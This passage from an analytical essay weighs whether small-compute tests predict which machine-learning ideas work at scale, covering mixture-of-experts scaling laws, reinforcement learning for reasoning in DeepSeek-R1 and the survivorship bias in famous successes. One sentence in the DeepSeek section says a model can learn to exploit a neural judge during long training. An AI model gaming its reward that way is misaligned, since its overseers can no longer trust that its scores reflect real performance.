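Adding experts lowered the loss at every size and with every router, but it helped large models less than small ones. Clark and colleagues described this with a formula in which L is the loss, N the number of active parameters and E the number of experts:

log L = a·log N + b·log E + c·log N·log E + d

The effect of using E experts in a model with N active parameters is (b + c·log N)·log E. The fitted b is negative, so more experts mean a lower loss, but c is positive, so the effect weakens as N grows. It reaches zero when log N = −b/c, which was at 937 billion active parameters for the even-assignment router, the best of the three, and at 85 billion and 83 billion for the other two.

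Their full formula also limits the benefit of very small and very large numbers of experts. For the best router and 64 experts, it gives roughly these results:

| Active parameters | Size of dense model with the same loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 15 million | 94 million | 6.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.9 billion | 3.0 |
| 175 billion (GPT-3's size) | 230 billion | 1.3 |

Every model was trained on the same number of tokens, so the ratio is also the compute-equivalent gain. The last row is an extrapolation to more than 100 times the largest size in the study. A gain of 1.3 would hardly justify storing dozens of times as many expert parameters.

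Clark and colleagues were more cautious about the vanishing point than some later accounts suggest. They said it would probably rise with more training text, and that an error in the second decimal place of b could move it by orders of magnitude. For the reinforcement-learning router, lowering the estimate of b by 0.01 would have cut the vanishing point from 85 billion to 9 billion. They also trained a model with 7 billion active parameters using that router, and it was still much better than a dense model of the same size. They recommended the design for any model up to 1.3 billion parameters and expected it to remain useful beyond 900 billion.

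Their finding had independent support from Mikel Artetxe and others at Meta, who had reported shortly before that the efficiency gap between mixture-of-experts and dense models narrowed with scale.

### Smaller experts and longer training

The forecast's weak point was its fixed amount of training text. With 130 billion tokens, the smallest model had about 8,700 tokens per active parameter and the largest had 100. A model at the vanishing point, with 937 billion active parameters, would have had 0.14, compared with the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended less than two months later. No laboratory would sensibly train such a model. As Clark and colleagues' models grew, they also received less training relative to their size, so the measured decline combined the effects of both changes.

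One of their side experiments suggests that this mattered. Training on four times as much text lowered the loss of the 15-million-parameter dense model by 0.05 and that of a version with 512 experts by 0.07.

*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) varied both the length of training and the size of the experts. Until then, most designers had made each expert as large as the feed-forward layer it replaced. The paper split each expert into G smaller ones and had the router choose G times as many. This keeps the compute in the experts the same but gives the router far more combinations to choose from. When G is 8, for example, choosing 1 of 64 experts becomes choosing 8 of 512, which raises the number of possible combinations from 64 to about 10^17.

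They ran more than 100 experiments and fitted this law:

L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

N is now the total number of parameters outside the embeddings, and D is the number of training tokens. By contrast, *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) lists Clark and colleagues' law as omitting both the amount of data and the size of the experts.

Krajewski and colleagues' law reverses the forecast when the best settings are used at each compute budget. Under their law, a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10^20 FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute, and beyond 10^25 FLOP the dense model needs more than 40 times as much. Experts of the traditional size are almost never the best choice. Very small experts also have a drawback, because the router has to score more of them. In one small model, splitting each expert into 16 gave worse results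 for the same training time than splitting it into 8.

Krajewski and colleagues argue that the reversal occurs because mixture-of-experts models need longer training before they become competitive. If the amount of text stays fixed while models grow, both designs end up badly undertrained, and the dense one performs better. However, their published formula does not reproduce this. At 130 billion tokens, its last term is about 0.72 for mixture-of-experts models and 1.03 for dense ones. That difference is enough for the formula to favour the mixture of experts at any size. Nobody fitted the formula to such badly undertrained models, so the explanation may still be right, but the fit is not evidence for it.

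The new forecast also depended on a longer extrapolation than the old one. Clark and colleagues extended their curve to a model about 700 times the size of their largest. Krajewski and colleagues' largest model had 3.7 billion parameters in total, and even the longest training in their study would have used only about 7 × 10^19 FLOP on it. Their forecast for 10^25 FLOP is for more than 100,000 times as much compute.

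### How large the gain is

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, tested the competing forecasts with over 300 models at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. They first worked out the best learning rate and number of tokens per training step for each design at each compute budget. They also found that mixture-of-experts and dense models should divide their compute differently. At 10^20 FLOP, their fits imply that the best mixture-of-experts model trains on about 1.5 times as much text as the best dense model and uses less compute per token. Giving both designs the same amount of text, as Clark and colleagues did, would therefore tend to disadvantage the mixture of experts.

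In these experiments the gain grew with compute. For a model that activates about 3% of its experts, the fitted law gives a compute-equivalent gain of about 2.9 at 10^18 FLOP, 4.6 at 10^20 and 7.2 at 10^22. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 1.26. Krajewski and colleagues also found that the gain grows with compute, but their figure at 10^20 FLOP was more than four times as large. Tian and colleagues suggest that the earlier figures were higher partly because Krajewski's team used a sparser model and kept the same training settings throughout.

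To check the prediction for 10^22 FLOP, Tian and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion. Both trained on the same trillion tokens, so the dense model used about seven times the compute. The dense model's loss fell faster at first, but by the end the two models' losses were within about 0.01 of each other. The mixture-of-experts model averaged 45.5 across a wide range of tests, and the dense model averaged 44.0. But on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the mixture-of-experts model scored 35.7 and the dense model 48.0.

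Microsoft AI's report of June 2026 shows that adding experts still helps in a model that is already very sparse. The team trained models of increasing size with 256, 512 or 1,024 experts per layer, each using 8 per token. At the largest scale, a few times 10^21 FLOP, 512 experts gave a gain of 1.19 over 256, and 1,024 gave 1.35. With 1,024 experts, the gain was 1.39 on code but only 1.13 on non-English text. These gains are in addition to any advantage the 256-expert version had over a dense model, which the team did not measure. The team chose 512 experts for the final model because 1,024 would have been less efficient to train and use.

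Microsoft AI's model alternates mixture-of-experts layers with small dense ones. The variant with a gain of 1.03 in FLOP but 0.82 in training time had experts in every layer, including a shared expert that processed every token. Without the shared expert, the figures were 0.94 and 0.73. Putting experts in every layer increases traffic between chips, which a count of arithmetic operations leaves out. To reduce this traffic, Microsoft AI's model also halves the length of each token's list of numbers before sending it to the experts.

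Other estimates are lower. Tian and colleagues note that DeepSeekMoE, an earlier DeepSeek model with 2.8 billion active parameters, performs about as well as a dense model with 7 billion, a gain of about 2.5. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a gain of 2 in their example of progress measured against different baselines. The estimates differ partly because the models differ in sparsity and because some teams tuned their dense baselines better than others. Even a gain of 2 is valuable to a laboratory that would otherwise have to double its largest training run, provided it has enough memory. Memory may be less of an obstacle than it seems, because by Tian and colleagues' account, *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) shows that mixture-of-experts models can outperform dense ones even with the same memory or the same total number of parameters.

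### What the rationing researcher would decide

No single experiment convinced the field, but DeepSeek-V3 is a reasonable choice for the decisive run. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The 1% budget is therefore 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and even the 0.1% budget is ten times the most compute used in Tian and colleagues' main experiments, where mixture-of-experts models already had a clear lead. Under the level rule, the researcher keeps the idea at 0.1%, 1% and 10%.

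Treating an earlier run as the decisive one would not change this. Training the largest Switch model that matched T5-XXL's compute per token took roughly 2 × 10^22 FLOP. At 0.1% of that compute, the gain under Tian and colleagues' law would still be almost 4. Shazeer and colleagues' successful 2017 test used about a five-millionth of DeepSeek-V3's compute.

Under the slope rule, the decision depends on how the researcher designs the test. If the training text increases along with the model, the gain rises from 2.9 to 4.6 between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP, and the researcher keeps the idea. If every model gets the same 130 billion tokens, the gain falls from about 6 to 3 as the models grow. The researcher then has no reason to continue under the slope rule, and extending the curve predicts almost no benefit at the sizes that matter. A careful researcher could therefore have dropped a good idea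 that someone using the cruder level rule would have kept.

More compute would not have corrected this mistake, because the better experiment uses less. If Clark and colleagues had trained every model on 100 tokens per active parameter, the ratio in their largest models, the largest models' runs would have stayed the same and all the others would have been shorter. The smallest models would have needed 1.5 billion tokens instead of 130 billion.

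## Reinforcement learning for reasoning

In January 2025, a month after releasing DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was built on the same base model but was far better at mathematics. Reinforcement learning (RL) raised its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The RL took less than 4% as many chip-hours as training the base model. Whether a researcher with little compute could have tested the method therefore depends on whether the compute used to train the base model is counted.

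### Learning from checked answers

DeepSeek used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which its researchers had introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of worked answers to the same question, and a program checks each one. In mathematics, the program compares the final result with the known answer, and in programming it runs the code on test cases. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. People don't have to write solutions or grade the intermediate steps.

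*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) defines the advantage of answer i, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group, as

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here G is the number of answers, r_i is the reward for answer i, and std is the standard deviation. Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly.

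Training adjusts the parameters to increase this quantity, averaged over the group and over many questions:

min(ρ_i·A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A_i) − β·D

The ratio ρ_i is the probability that the updated model would write answer i, divided by the probability under the version that wrote it. The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so raising a good answer's probability, or lowering a bad one's, beyond that range in one update brings no benefit. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for this. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network of about the same size to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and compute.

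### Why a weak base model learns almost nothing

If every answer in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that question. When each answer has a probability p of being right, the chance that at least one of G answers is right is

1 − (1 − p)^G

With 16 answers per question, the chance that at least one is right is 1.6% for a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time, and 93% for one that succeeds 15.6% of the time, as R1-Zero did on AIME at the start of training. DeepSeek used 32 questions in each training step. At these rates, the weaker model would find a right answer to about one question every two steps, and the stronger model to about 30 questions per step. The weaker model would need about 2,700 answers per question, 170 times as many, to have the same 93% chance.

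It would also learn less from its few successes, because some could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right 0.1% of the time, and RL would reinforce whatever reasoning came before a correct guess.

The calculation assumes that all questions are equally hard. In practice, a model that averages 15.6% solves some questions often and others never, so fewer than 93% of its groups would contain a right answer. A weak model can also learn from easier questions. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a planned sequence of training problems to address those the model never solves.

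In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much the base model matters, using chess because they could afford to train a series of chess models from scratch. They pretrained the models on human games, fine-tuned them on sample lines of play, and then applied RL using puzzles with known solutions. Models with a lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after the same amount of RL, and models trained on more games also improved faster. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern when pretrained on mathematical text. RL helped even a chess model with 20 million parameters, which suggests that a small model's main obstacle is its low success rate on the task rather than its size.

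### Earlier ways to make models reason

In 2022 Jason Wei and others at Google introduced chain-of-thought prompting, which includes intermediate steps in the prompt's worked examples so that the model writes out its own steps. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the method raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 17.9% to 56.9%. The accuracy of the version with 8 billion parameters fell from 4.9% to 4.1%.

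The smaller PaLM took about 1.5% of the larger one's training compute, so a researcher limited to training a model with 1% of that compute would have dropped the technique under the level rule. But anyone with access to the finished large model could have discovered the technique's value in an afternoon.

In 2021, OpenAI researchers led by Karl Cobbe published GSM8K and a method that used a trained verifier, a second model that scores many sampled solutions so that the best one can be selected. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model.

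STaR, which Eric Zelikman and others presented in 2022, is closer to RL. A model writes worked answers, a program keeps the ones that reach the right result, the model is fine-tuned on those, and the cycle repeats. The method worked with a 6-billion-parameter model but failed with GPT-2, even on arithmetic. Zelikman and others concluded that the initial model must already do better than chance for the method to work.

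OpenAI presented its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. It reported that the model's accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and more time spent reasoning, but it did not publish how much compute it used. DeepSeek's run is therefore a better basis for estimating a test budget.

### DeepSeek's failures and successes

Most developers fine-tuned a model on human-written solutions before applying RL. DeepSeek skipped this step for R1-Zero because it suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model tried. It prompted the model only to give its reasoning and then an answer. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and the required format. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to judge the reasoning, because a model can learn to exploit such a judge during long training.

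Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers. The answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was nearly absent early in training and surged after step 8,000. DeepSeek presents this as a sign that the model taught itself to reconsider its work. However, DeepSeek also doubled the maximum answer length at about step 8,200, and both accuracy and length jumped at that point, so some of the late change may have come from the higher limit.

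R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for general use, added fine-tuning and more RL. It scored 79.8% on AIME, about the same as o1's 79.2%. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the training cost $294,000: $202,000 for R1-Zero, $82,000 for R1 and $10,000 for creating data. This excludes the base model and all the earlier experiments.

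DeepSeek first tried RL on a dense model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion, but these "consistently failed to yield meaningful improvements" on AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves instead of reasoning better. DeepSeek then moved to models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters, and all three improved substantially. It advises other researchers to use large models when they test RL without prior fine-tuning.

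A researcher who could afford to test only the first two models would have had good reason to stop. But other results in the same paper show that size was not the only obstacle. DeepSeek also applied RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba. After about 10,000 steps, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version and 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. On the 2025 exam, it scored 18.1%, compared with 4.6% for the instruction-tuned version. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the lead over the instruction-tuned version amounts to about four questions, but a similar lead on the 2025 exam makes luck a less likely explanation.

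Alibaba released Qwen2-Math-7B in August 2024, a month before o1, so the model could not have learned to reason by training on o1's answers. Its advantage over the 7-billion-parameter model that failed was probably its extra training on mathematics, which would have raised its initial success rate, but DeepSeek did not test this. DeepSeek also reports promising results from a pilot with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips, which gave it the confidence to train the largest model.

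A small model can also improve a good deal on ordinary problems without solving any as hard as those on AIME. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) applied RL to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using problems ordered from easy to hard, and tested the models on similar ones. Models of every size improved, and larger ones generally learned more from the same amount of compute. The gains were mostly confined to mathematics. Programming scores barely changed, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

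Once R1 existed, fine-tuning a smaller model on R1's answers worked better than training it with RL, even at 32 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-32B scored 47.0% on AIME after DeepSeek trained it with RL, and 72.6% after fine-tuning on R1's answers. This technique, called distillation, also takes much less compute, but someone must first train the stronger model.

### Slow starts and changing rankings

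Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia GB200 chips to study how RL improves with compute. Most of their experiments applied it to a model with 8 billion parameters, using mathematics problems. The success rate followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate before RL, A is the ceiling that the method approaches, and C is the compute used. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B = 2, close to a value fitted for the paper's best recipe, a run achieves 1% of the eventual gain with a tenth of C_mid and 99% with ten times C_mid. A very short test of a good method can therefore show almost no benefit.

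Two methods can also change places. Suppose method X can add at most 30 percentage points and is halfway there after 1,000 chip-hours, while method Y can add 40 but needs 2,000 hours to get halfway. With B = 2 for both, their gains in percentage points are:

| Chip-hours | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 15.0 | 8.0 |
| 2,000 | 24.0 | 20.0 |
| 4,000 | 28.2 | 32.0 |
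| 8,000 | 29.5 | 37.6 |

A researcher with 2,000 hours would choose X under the level rule. They would keep Y if they applied the slope rule to run length instead of model size, because Y's gain rises from 39% of X's to 53% and then 83% as the run gets longer.

Khatri and colleagues found that some training choices that looked worse early on gave better results later. Allowing answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed the early gains but led to a higher final score. Training on more questions at a time also looked worse at first and better later. Most other choices mainly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling. One exception was a more precise number format in the network's last layer, which raised the estimated ceiling of one recipe from 52% to 61%.

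RL can trail a simpler method early in training. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) compares RL with rejection fine-tuning, which, like STaR, trains a model on its own successful answers. In the artificial task used for the comparison, a model shortens strings of symbols according to fixed rules. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but then levelled off, while RL kept improving and overtook it, with the largest lead on the hardest problems. A researcher who applied the level rule early would have dropped RL.

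Abdulsalam and colleagues could check every step, so they could also see why rejection fine-tuning and GRPO had different effects. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to copy everything in a successful answer, including invalid steps that didn't make that answer wrong. GRPO also learns from failed answers, where invalid steps are more common, so it makes those steps less likely.

The early part of a run can still predict what comes later. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curve to the first 8,000 chip-hours of several runs and correctly predicted the results at 16,000. A fit to the first 50,000 hours of their largest run predicted the result at 100,000. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) also extended their curves to almost twice the compute. Their predictions were reliable for mathematics but less so for programming and planning.

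Doubling the compute is a much smaller extrapolation than the hundredfold jump from a 1% test to a decisive run. Khatri and colleagues also left roughly the first 1,500 hours out of their fits, because including the earliest part made the fits less stable. A test 1% the size of their largest run would take 1,000 hours, so it would end before the period used in the fits.

Predicting from one model size to another looks more promising. Tan and colleagues fitted a formula to models with up to 32 billion parameters and used it to predict how efficiently the 72-billion-parameter model would learn. The prediction was close, and the same kind of formula fitted Meta's Llama models. This supports the slope rule, provided the smallest models can solve some of the problems.

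### Whether RL only sharpens the base model

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that RL mostly makes a model better at finding answers it could already produce. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. The RL-trained models beat their base models with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts.

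Both results can hold at once. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. With 256 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. If RL raises its success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, average accuracy rises from 5% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. Yue and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their own training runs, where accuracy with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 declined.

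With enough attempts, a model could reach the right answer by luck, so the researchers read the base model's solutions to problems that it rarely solved. For 24 of the 25 such problems on GSM8K, at least one correct answer had valid reasoning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the objection with a smaller test. RL enabled a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve 29 GSM8K problems that it previously got wrong, but the same model without RL solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

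This sharpening is useful even if RL does nothing else, because someone who needs an answer usually can't tell which of 256 attempts is right. Taking the most common answer is a poor substitute. DeepSeek found that a majority vote over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

Other experiments suggest that RL can do more. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' symbol task, solving the two hardest groups of problems one basic step at a time would have exceeded the output limit. The base model solved none of them in 1,024 attempts. The RL-trained model learned valid shortcuts that combined several steps, and solved many of these problems within 16 attempts. The shortcuts became common only after thousands of training steps. The team found a similar effect when it trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits.

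Cheng and colleagues found both effects in the same model. After RL on mathematics, Qwen3-14B usually did better than the base model with one attempt and worse with 1,024, especially on mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, RL raised the score from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34.0% to 51.0% with 1,024. The trained model used fewer different methods for each question, yet 12.7% of its answers followed a method that did not appear in 16 answers from the base model. Sixteen answers are too few to show that the base model could never have used those methods.

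Shen and colleagues found that on easy chess puzzles, RL mostly strengthened moves the model already preferred, but on hard puzzles it could bring out correct moves that the model had almost never made. It also reinforced some wrong moves. The number of puzzles that larger models solved within 16 attempts barely changed.

Yue and colleagues' account fits well with the results of short training on standard mathematics problems. The evidence for new strategies comes mostly from long training and from tasks on which the base model rarely succeeded. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would change their result. Under either account, RL needs some successes to build on. In the symbol task, for example, 60% of the training problems were easy enough to solve with the basic steps alone.

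If the objection is right and RL mainly brings out answers the base model can already produce, researchers can look for those answers before training. Sampling 256 answers to each of the 30 AIME questions produces 7,680 answers, about 0.14% of the number R1-Zero generated during training. A pass@256 near zero would suggest that the base model was too weak, though a high score would not prove that RL could make its occasional successes reliable.

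### Cheap replications

After DeepSeek published its method, others reproduced parts of it very cheaply. In January 2025, Jiayi Pan and others at Berkeley spent less than $30 training a 3-billion-parameter model to combine given numbers to reach a target, and the model learned to check its own attempts. Two months later, Zichen Liu and others trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 27 hours on eight A100 chips and reported a score of 43.3% on AIME 2024. Yue and colleagues tested that model and found that its accuracy with a single attempt was nearly 30 percentage points higher than its base model's.

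These results are weaker evidence than they look. Much of the gain from a short run can come from learning to present answers in the expected format. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found that this effect was much larger than the improvement in reasoning, which was modest and came with longer training. In 2025 Rulin Shao and others trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its score on a standard mathematics test still rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 with correct rewards. This suggests that some Qwen models improve for reasons mostly unrelated to the reward.

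The base models may also have picked up reasoning habits in pretraining. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) applied RL to a 32-billion-parameter model and found that words associated with reflection appeared in its answers before RL began. DeepSeek says that some web pages in DeepSeek-V3's training text contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it did not add them deliberately.

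Finally, the people who ran these replications knew that the method worked and roughly how to set it up. A researcher in early 2024 would have had to spend part of the budget finding that out.

### The verdict with and without the base model

If R1-Zero is the decisive run, the RL alone took 101,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. Khatri and colleagues estimate that this was 3.75% of the compute used to pretrain the base model, so pretraining and RL together took about 2.8 million chip-hours.

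| | RL only | RL and base model |
|---|---|---|
| Full cost | 101,000 hours, $202,000 | 2.8 million hours, $5.5 million |
| 10% | 10,100 hours, $20,000 | 280,000 hours, $550,000 |
| 1% | 1,010 hours, $2,000 | 28,000 hours, $55,000 |
| 0.1% | 101 hours, $200 | 2,800 hours, $5,500 |

If the base model is free, the researcher can spend the whole budget on RL. Liu and others' run took 216 hours on slower chips, which is well within the 1% budget and close to the 0.1% budget. Under the level rule, the researcher therefore keeps the idea with a 1% or 10% budget if the base model is good at mathematics. A researcher who started with a model like DeepSeek's first 7-billion-parameter one would drop the idea.

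The verdict is less certain for someone working in August 2024 without a proven recipe. Qwen2-Math-7B has about a fifth as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3 uses on each token. If DeepSeek sampled as many answers per step as it did for R1-Zero, at the same length, the 1% budget would cover only about 500 of the 10,000 steps. That may not have been enough to beat the instruction-tuned version's 7.9%, although the answers were probably shorter, which would allow more steps. A 10% budget would probably have been enough, since it would cover about half the run.

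The slope rule favours RL if the base models are free. Three small Qwen models would fit within the 1% budget, and Tan and colleagues' results suggest that the larger ones would learn more efficiently. The researcher would need to include easier problems, because the smallest models might show no trend on AIME alone.

Counting the base model reverses the verdict at 1%. That budget is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, enough to pretrain a 7-billion-parameter model on roughly 800 billion tokens, with little left for RL. DeepSeek does not identify the two models that failed, but its published models of those sizes took about 1% to 3% of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute. The models that gained from RL took much more, as their developers' published token counts show:

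| Base model | Share of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute | AIME 2024 score after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B | about 10% | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek-V2, 230 billion parameters | about 30% | not given |
| Qwen2.5-32B | about 105% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 77.9% |

By this measure, the 32-billion-parameter model was a large test. It is dense, and Alibaba trained it on 18 trillion tokens, so training it took slightly more compute than training DeepSeek-V3. Even the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, took about 1.6% as much.

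If the base model is counted, the researcher drops the idea under the level rule at 0.1% and 1%. At 10%, a model like Qwen2-Math-7B is only just within the compute budget, so the researcher probably keeps the idea. The slope rule does not help at 1% if the test is AIME, since all three models would be weaker than the ones that failed. It might help with easier problems, because even very small models can improve on tasks they sometimes solve. The researcher would then have to trust that gains on school problems would carry over to contest problems in a model that needs a hundred times more compute.

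A single researcher in 2024 had no reason to count the compute used to train the base model, because Alibaba, Meta and others had already trained such models for other purposes and were giving them away. If the whole field had rationed compute, researchers might have had no base models that strong to download, and would have tried RL on models like the two that failed.

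## Advances that were cheap to find, and expensive bets that failed

Neural networks, GPT-3, mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning for reasoning are well known because they worked. Laboratories seldom publish expensive tests that failed, so we cannot tell from these four successes how often such tests succeed, since the field could have run 8 large tests or 800 to get them.

### Reasoning backwards from successes

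A researcher whose idea did poorly in a small test wants to know how likely it is to work at full scale. Famous successes instead show how often good ideas did badly in small tests, and these two probabilities can be very different.

The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose a field has 1,000 ideas, of which 20 would work at full scale. Small tests wrongly reject 5 of those 20 and correctly reject 882 of the other 980. A historian who studied only the 20 good ideas would find that a quarter of them had failed small tests, and might conclude that small tests are unreliable. But a laboratory that gave every rejected idea a large test would run 887 tests to find 5 successes, or one success per 177 tests. About one in eight of the 113 ideas that passed the small tests would work at full scale.

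Measuring them would require examples of all four combinations of small and large results. Some are on record:

| | Good at large scale | Disappointing at large scale |
|---|---|---|
| Good in small tests | Transformers; mixture-of-experts models; the training algorithm Muon, after a dispute | MiniMax's mixture of cheap and full attention; strict filtering of web text, if compute is plentiful |
| Poor in small tests | GPT-3's arithmetic; reinforcement learning on contest mathematics; predicting several tokens at once; unfiltered web text, if compute is plentiful | Removing only repetitive web pages; the training algorithm Lion |

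Ideas that do badly at both scales are probably the most common and the hardest to document. A laboratory rarely pays for a large test after a poor small one, and rarely publishes either result. Both examples in the table come from studies that compared many alternatives at once, and neither study tested models above moderate size. An idea that does badly in small tests but well in large ones is discovered when somebody pays for a large test despite the poor small result. The number of examples in each cell therefore does not show how common each outcome is.

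### Thirty-six innovations and what they cost

Barnett's catalogue of 36 innovations is the broadest evidence on how much compute it takes to introduce a new idea. He chose the innovations by tracing what Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors used, and left out often-cited ideas that neither family adopted. His compute totals include the side experiments in each original paper.

Total compute per innovation ranges from negligible to 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP, with the transformer near the low end at 4 × 10^19 FLOP. About half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute. By the catalogue's figures, 25 of the 36 took less than 1% of DeepSeek-V3's training compute, and 23 took less than 0.1%, so even a strict test budget would have covered the original experiments for most of them.

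Eight of the nine innovations that needed almost no compute are more efficient ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers can check that the results are as good without training a whole model. Testing them can still require a lot of hardware. Researchers tested one method of dividing a model among chips on the equivalent of about 480 Nvidia H100s. A researcher short of compute would have to borrow a large cluster to run such a test, but only for a short time.

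Among the innovations that needed appreciable compute, the amount grew by a factor of 2.5 a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). The compute that a dollar buys grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so cheaper chips do not explain the rise. If the trend continued, the median requirement would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, about three times GPT-3's training compute.

These figures measure the compute researchers used, which may be much more than they needed. Barnett estimates that the experiments behind Chinchilla's scaling law used about 10^23 FLOP, although two runs of 10^21 FLOP were enough to show that the older recipe was worse. Researchers with more hardware also tended to use more compute, so part of the growth may reflect the hardware they had available.

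Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several upcoming tokens at once instead of just the next one, took the most compute of any entry. Its original experiments used more compute than training GPT-3 did. Fabian Gloeckle and others, who introduced it in 2024, found that it made small models worse at programming problems and larger ones better. A researcher who tested only the small models and followed the level rule would have dropped it.

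Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to dramatically slow the discovery of better algorithms. He notes that researchers under a cap would use compute more sparingly, so his method may overestimate what they would lose. But his totals leave out failed experiments and later, larger tests, as well as the earlier work that each innovation built on, the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and everything done after pretraining, including reinforcement learning for reasoning.

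The catalogue also has a selection problem, because it includes only ideas that a company trusted enough to put into a very large model. It omits any idea whose value was too expensive for anyone to demonstrate, even if the idea cost little to invent.

### Sutskever's case for modest compute

In November 2025 Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that research needs some compute, but probably not the largest amount available. He said that AlexNet used two graphics cards, and that no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64, equivalent to perhaps two of today's cards. He added that OpenAI's work on o1 was arguably not the most compute-heavy project in the world. He acknowledged that much more compute helps a company build the best possible system.

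Patel objected that the transformer did not become famous immediately, and that people adopted it because it kept working in larger and larger tests. Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how a company with 50 ideas could recognise the next transformer without as much compute as its rivals.

Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion. He said that its rivals use much of their compute to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects, so their lead in research compute is smaller than it looks. He added that a company doing something different does not need the largest possible scale to prove its approach. Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone.

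Sutskever's examples are stronger than his concession suggests. The transformer already had a large advantage over the LSTM at 1% of the compute used in 2017, and AlexNet's decisive run took less than a week on two gaming cards. In both cases, modest compute was enough to find the idea and show its value. However, he left out GPT-3, whose value could be shown only with an expensive training run. His third example, o1, also depended on a strong base model, which had to be paid for.

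He also acknowledged that compute was once the obstacle. In the 1990s, he said, people had good ideas but could give only very small demonstrations, which convinced nobody. He claims that researchers now have enough compute to prove an idea. His company's strategy depends on this being true, and he chose his examples from famous successes, which tend to have large effects.

Patel's question about the 50 ideas is harder to answer when the effects are small. A tenfold gain will usually show up even in a careless test, but poor tuning can easily hide a 1.4-fold gain or create the appearance of one.

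### The optimizers that seemed to fade

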